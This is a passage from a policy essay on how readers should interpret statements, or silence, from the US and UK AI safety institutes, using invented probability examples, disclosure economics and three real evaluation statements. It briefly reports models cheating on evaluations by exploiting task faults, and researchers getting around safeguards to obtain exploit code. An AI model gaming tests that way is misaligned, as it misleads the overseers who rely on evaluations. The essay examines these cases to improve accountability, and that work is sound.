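A statute would protect CAISI from being abolished by a simple announcement. Transformer argues that it would also help to insulate the centre from political influence and attract staff who want a stable employer. A statute could also give CAISI the authority, which it now lacks, to publish a developer's secrets over the developer's objection.

Mahmood, a Trump supporter, also argues that Congress should establish the centre in law to protect it from political turnover. His main concern is that a future Democratic administration might assign it work on diversity and bias. A Democratic congresswoman wants a law too, which suggests that the worry about political interference is not partisan, although the two expect the interference to come from different people.

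But a statute preserves whatever tasks Congress writes into it. Mahmood would make CAISI a "front door" through which companies ask the government for help, for instance with deregulation, and would have it send a quarterly report with a classified annex to senior officials and congressional leaders. A centre built to that plan would be secure and useful to the government but a poor witness against the companies it was meant to help. The stated purpose of H.R. 9363, to "ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research and evaluation, would allow either that plan or a more independent one.

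Fixed terms would address what happened to Burns only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. Without such limits, a fixed term makes a dismissal more conspicuous but doesn't prevent it. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but in August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post within hours of the release of weak employment figures, more than two years before her term was due to end.

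The Office for Budget Responsibility, which Parliament put into law in 2011, is a better British precedent. It sees confidential spending plans before each budget and states publicly whether it endorses the Treasury's estimates of what new policies will cost. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair, and the Treasury funds it. A public witness on AI would do a similar job, but the large difference is that an American developer can refuse to show UK AISI a model, while the government must show the office its plans.

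A rule on publication would do more for readers than a statute alone or a fixed term. A duty to publish would help more than a right to publish, because a director who lacked the courage to use a right could still tell an angry minister or company that the law required publication. Published summaries of the two American proposals mention no such duty for CAISI's own findings.

The duty would need exceptions for working attacks, classified tests and real trade secrets, and officials would be tempted to apply them too broadly. Parliament and Congress could limit this by requiring each institute to publish a list, perhaps every six months, of the reports it had completed but not released. The list would also show whether the institute, the developer or another part of the government had asked for each delay. Developers might object that readers would take even an entry on the list as a sign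 of bad news, but readers could infer little from an entry if favorable reports were listed as often as unfavorable ones.

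## How much a statement, or silence, should change a reader's mind

Readers can learn from a published report, and sometimes from a missing one. How much they learn depends on what the institute would have done if the truth had been different. When an institute announces that it found no serious flaw in a model's safeguards, readers learn a lot if it would almost never have said so about a badly flawed model. But if it would have said the same about a badly flawed model, because its tests were weak or a minister wanted good news, they learn nothing from the announcement.

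How much an institute's statement or silence should change a reader's mind depends mainly on how often its tests find flaws that exist and on which results it publishes. Readers seldom know either precisely, but rough guesses are enough to show which statements deserve attention.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an institute tests 1,000 models, of which 200 have a serious flaw. A reader who knows only this should put the chance that any one model is flawed at 20%. The institute detects the flaw in 70% of the flawed models, never mistakes a sound model for a flawed one, and never publishes bad news.

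The tests find 140 of the 200 flaws and miss 60. All 800 sound models pass, so 860 models get a clean result, and 60 of those are flawed:

60 / 860 ≈ 7%

A clean statement should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 7%. This is true whether the institute publishes all of its clean results or only some, because it cannot tell which of them are mistaken.

What readers should infer from silence depends heavily on that number. Suppose the institute publishes 90% of its clean results. It stays silent about the 140 models in which it found a flaw and about 86 clean ones, of which six have a flaw it missed. So 146 of the 226 models it is silent about are flawed:

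146 / 226 ≈ 65%

If the institute publishes only 10% of its clean results, it is silent about 914 of the 1,000 models, and 194 of those (about 21%) are flawed. Under a blanket ban on publishing, it is silent about all 1,000, and the chance that a model is flawed stays at 20%.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before any news, *d* the share of flaws the tests find and *c* the share of clean results the institute publishes, the chance of a flaw is

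*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*) after a clean statement, and

*p*(1 − *c*(1 − *d*)) / (1 − *c*(1 − *pd*)) after silence.

The table shows how the results change with the quality of the tests.

| Share of flaws the tests find | After a clean statement | After silence, if 90% of clean results appear | After silence, if 10% appear | Under a blanket ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 48% | 21% | 20% |
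| 70% | 7% | 65% | 21% | 20% |
| 95% | 1% | 70% | 22% | 20% |

Better tests make an institute's statement that it found no problems much more reassuring, but if the institute rarely publishes, they barely change what readers can infer from its silence.

Readers may not know which publishing rule applies. A reader who thinks the 90% rule, the 10% rule and the ban are equally likely should put the chance of a flaw after silence at 540 in 2,140, or about 25%. This is much closer to 20% than to 65% because silence is evidence that the institute rarely publishes.

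### Fitting the example to the institutes

A starting point of 20% is far too low for some flaws. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If 950 of the 1,000 models had a universal jailbreak, tests that found 70% of them would miss 285. Only 335 models would get a clean result, and 85% of those would be flawed, so a report that testers found no jailbreak would usually mean they had run out of time.

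The share of flaws that testers find also depends on the model. If UK AISI had spent only five hours on each system, it would have broken the one that took ten minutes and reported a clean result for the one that took more than seven hours.

Real tests can raise false alarms too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model can appear to have an ability when it has instead exploited a fault in the task. If the tests wrongly flagged 10% of the 800 sound models, the institute would report flaws in 220 models, and only 140 of those reports (64%) would be right.

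Political or commercial pressure might lead an institute to report some bad results as clean if its legal basis, appointments, money and publications depend on others. If it did this for half of the 140 flawed models it found, and published every clean result, it would issue 930 clean statements, 130 of them about flawed models. The chance that a model reported as clean was flawed would then be 14% instead of 7%.

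Unlike the invented institute, UK AISI does publish bad results, as it did in its report on GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an institute published half of its bad results and a tenth of its clean ones. It would be silent about 844 models, of which 124 (15%) would be flawed, so its silence would be mildly reassuring. A reader could apply this to UK AISI only after learning that it had tested the model and that the developer could not block the report, and neither fact is usually public.

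CAISI's situation is closer to the blanket ban, at least for closed American models, so readers can infer almost nothing, good or bad, from its silence about one of them.

### Why silence is bad news in some markets

In 1981, two economists took a much harsher view of silence. One of them, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller has counted them and may be vague, but may not lie. If he says the box contains at least six, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what he has said, so he does best by telling them the true number.

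Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers suspect that anything he conceals is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to their decision.

These results need several conditions:

- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers can check what he says, also at no cost.
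- Buyers know that he has the information.
- He wants them to think as well of the product as possible.

Milgrom acknowledges that his version also takes verification to an extreme, since buyers can even check the claim "I have reported everything I know."

An institute fails to meet each of the four conditions in at least some cases. If it publishes, it may lose access to the next model, break the law or help an attacker. Readers can't check its findings unless the model is open-weight, and they often don't know whether anyone has run the relevant tests. The institute isn't selling the model, and someone else may decide whether it can make a statement. Developers fit the theory somewhat better because they know a lot about their models and want to look good, but disclosure can harm them too.

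Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst he has heard. Someone reading the summary of a very long system card can sensibly assume the same about what it omits, since OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 left out UK AISI's jailbreaks.

#### When nobody knows whether there was a test

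Later economists dropped the condition that buyers know the seller is informed. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would move their firm's share price but not its future earnings. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* credits Dye and others with the explanation that a silent seller may have nothing to disclose. Sellers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also find that investors' uncertainty leads to only partial disclosure.

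Suppose the invented institute tests only half the models, chosen without regard to flaws, and readers don't know which half. It still publishes 90% of its clean results. It is silent about 500 untested models, 100 of them flawed, and 113 tested ones, 73 of them flawed. When the institute is silent about a model, the chance that the model is flawed is therefore 173 in 613, or 28%, instead of 65%.

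By refusing to say which companies have given UK AISI early access, the British government therefore also protects any company with a bad result, whether or not ministers intend this.

What readers expect also affects how much they should infer from silence. In *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), the owner of an asset can pay for a test and then hide the score. If buyers expect every owner to take the test, they treat a missing score as the worst possible result. Similarly, the more routinely developers submitted their models for testing, the more suspicious it would look when one of them produced no result.

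Silence under a blanket ban gives readers no reason to change their minds, because it is equally likely whatever the quality of the product. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral news. CAISI's ban may be unfair to developers with good results, who lose a chance to have them confirmed, but it does not make their models look worse.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Grossman and Milgrom study sellers who describe their own products. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) considers an intermediary that examines sellers' products and decides what to tell buyers. It shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

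*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes how a certifier can take most of the money in a market while telling buyers very little. In an invented version of the argument, products' values are spread evenly from £0 to £100, and only the sellers know what each product is worth. A certifier sells certificates for just under £50 each and promises to reveal only who bought one. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, and will pay £50, the average value, for a product with one, so nearly every seller buys a certificate. The certifier ends up with almost all the money, and buyers learn only that a certified product is not one of the very worst.

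The model assumes a single honest, profit-seeking certifier that charges sellers and commits to its disclosure rule in advance, and sellers who know the quality of their own products. But the institutes charge developers no fee, make no profit, have published no binding rule on what they will disclose, and are not the only testers. Developers also don't fully know what their models can do, which is why they value outsiders' attacks on those models.

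Part of the argument still applies, namely that a developer can benefit from having been tested even if the public never learns the result. When Google cited UK AISI's testing to answer critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it used the test much as a seller uses the certificate in Lizzeri's model. An institute that receives access rather than money from developers may be tempted to let them use its name this way.

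Celik and Strausz find that a certifier seeking the most profit will bring out everything sellers already know but hold back on new test results. Sellers who expect to do well value informative tests most, and the certifier has to leave them a larger share of the gain so that they don't settle for a cheaper certificate. A publicly funded institute doesn't have this reason to hold back, so it is better placed than a commercial certifier to produce new findings. When METR confirmed what Anthropic had redacted, it was confirming information the company already had, whereas the jailbreaks UK AISI found were new.

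Saying little protects a certifier from pressure. According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing, but the certifier has to reveal something when quality depends on what producers invest. A silent institute would be hard to corrupt, but its tests would give a developer no public reason to build better filters.

*Coarse Grades* studies a certifier that wants to inform the public, which is a closer match for the institutes. It argues that when certification is voluntary, rough grades can leave the public better informed than exact ones, because firms of middling quality will apply for a "pass" but would avoid a published 60 out of 100. American appliance labels follow a similar pattern. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met an energy-efficiency standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label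 gives figures. As long as developers can refuse access, there is a respectable case for UK AISI to publish short verdicts instead of full scores. That doesn't justify leaving out the company's name, since a pass is useless to a buyer who doesn't know what passed.

Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. METR and other private reviewers provide some competition, and METR has obtained the right to disclose things that neither institute is known to have disclosed. But developers choose their private reviewers and might seek lenient ones.

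### Three real statements

#### UK AISI on Mythos Preview

In April 2026 UK AISI stated that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks from the inside, because it had completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. A model without this ability would almost never complete all 32 steps, so the statement leaves little doubt that Mythos Preview had it. The main remaining doubt is whether the model cheated. The April post doesn't mention any check for cheating, and in July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

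The same post stated that the model could not complete the industrial range, "Cooling Tower". That statement rules out much less. If the model had ten attempts there too, ten failures would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The institute had also capped each attempt on the ranges at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. Shah reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower a month later.

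#### CAISI on Kimi K3

According to the one-line summary of the joint assessment on UK AISI's list of posts, the Chinese model Kimi K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". This rules out Kimi K3 having matched those models on the institutes' tests, at least with the effort they put in. The summary doesn't give the size of the gap, and the title calls the assessment preliminary.

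The White House had halted CAISI's other reports a month earlier, and it might not have let this one appear if the Chinese model had won. But a filter on publication does not make an honest finding false, just as the 7% in the invented example did not depend on how many clean results appeared. The filter matters more to someone who reads only CAISI's published comparisons and concludes that American models always win. UK AISI also put its name to this finding, and Moonshot had promised to release the model's parameters, so others would soon have discovered an error.

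#### Anthropic on CAISI's view of Fable 5

The relayed statement dates from the end of the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's account supplies some of the details the commerce secretary left out when he vouched for the company's safeguards.

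Anthropic then wrote that CAISI's researchers had tried the safeguards from before and after this change, and agreed with the company that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not describe CAISI's tests or publish anything CAISI had written. But it had just lost the use of its best products for more than two weeks, and it would have been reckless to misreport the views of a government body whose goodwill it needed. Readers can therefore reasonably rule out the possibility that CAISI's researchers had called the safeguards poor.

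CAISI's agreement that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" rules out little else. The phrase has no threshold, so CAISI could have found several weaknesses and still agreed. It also describes both the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got around, and the new ones, so it is no evidence that the repair worked. Anthropic's figure of 99% is more informative, though it concerns only one technique. CAISI's silence afterwards adds almost no evidence, since officials had told it that month to stop publishing.

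### What an institute could state without revealing secrets

Most of what readers need in order to judge a statement is not secret. An institute could publish something like this invented text on the day a model is released:

> We tested a near-final version of this model for nine working days in March. We received a version without refusals. We asked to see the design of the input filter, and the developer declined. In 60 hours of attacks on the safeguards, we found no universal jailbreak. We have not tested the released version. The developer checked this text for trade secrets and requested no changes. No minister or official outside the institute approved it.

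Readers can better estimate what share of flaws an institute's tests would have found if they know what the institute saw and for how long. Suppose a reader of the invented example thinks the tests are equally likely to find 30% or 95% of flaws. After a clean statement, that reader should put the chance of a flaw at about 9%. Details showing which rate was right would change that to 15% if the tests find 30% of flaws, or 1% if they find 95%. The joint reports of 2024 left out the number of days the institutes had access.

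If a report includes a line on what the developer refused to share, readers can see which claims the tests could not check. A developer might dislike this line more than any other, and could threaten to withdraw if the institute insisted on it. But the line would not help an attacker, because it would reveal only that a design exists and that the testers had not seen it.

UK AISI has already published admissions of this kind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute said it could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

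The names of the people who approved a statement help readers judge whether the institute would have been free to report the opposite. This matters most for CAISI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. A statement from CAISI should disclose whether that office saw a draft and what the office changed.

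An institute could still leave out any awkward line unless it adopted a fixed form and promised to publish one for every model it tests, with "we cannot say" as a permitted answer. Readers would then know that a model without a form had not been tested, and would notice any line the institute had declined to fill in. They could not check the answers, but they could detect withholding, as Milgrom's sceptical buyers can.
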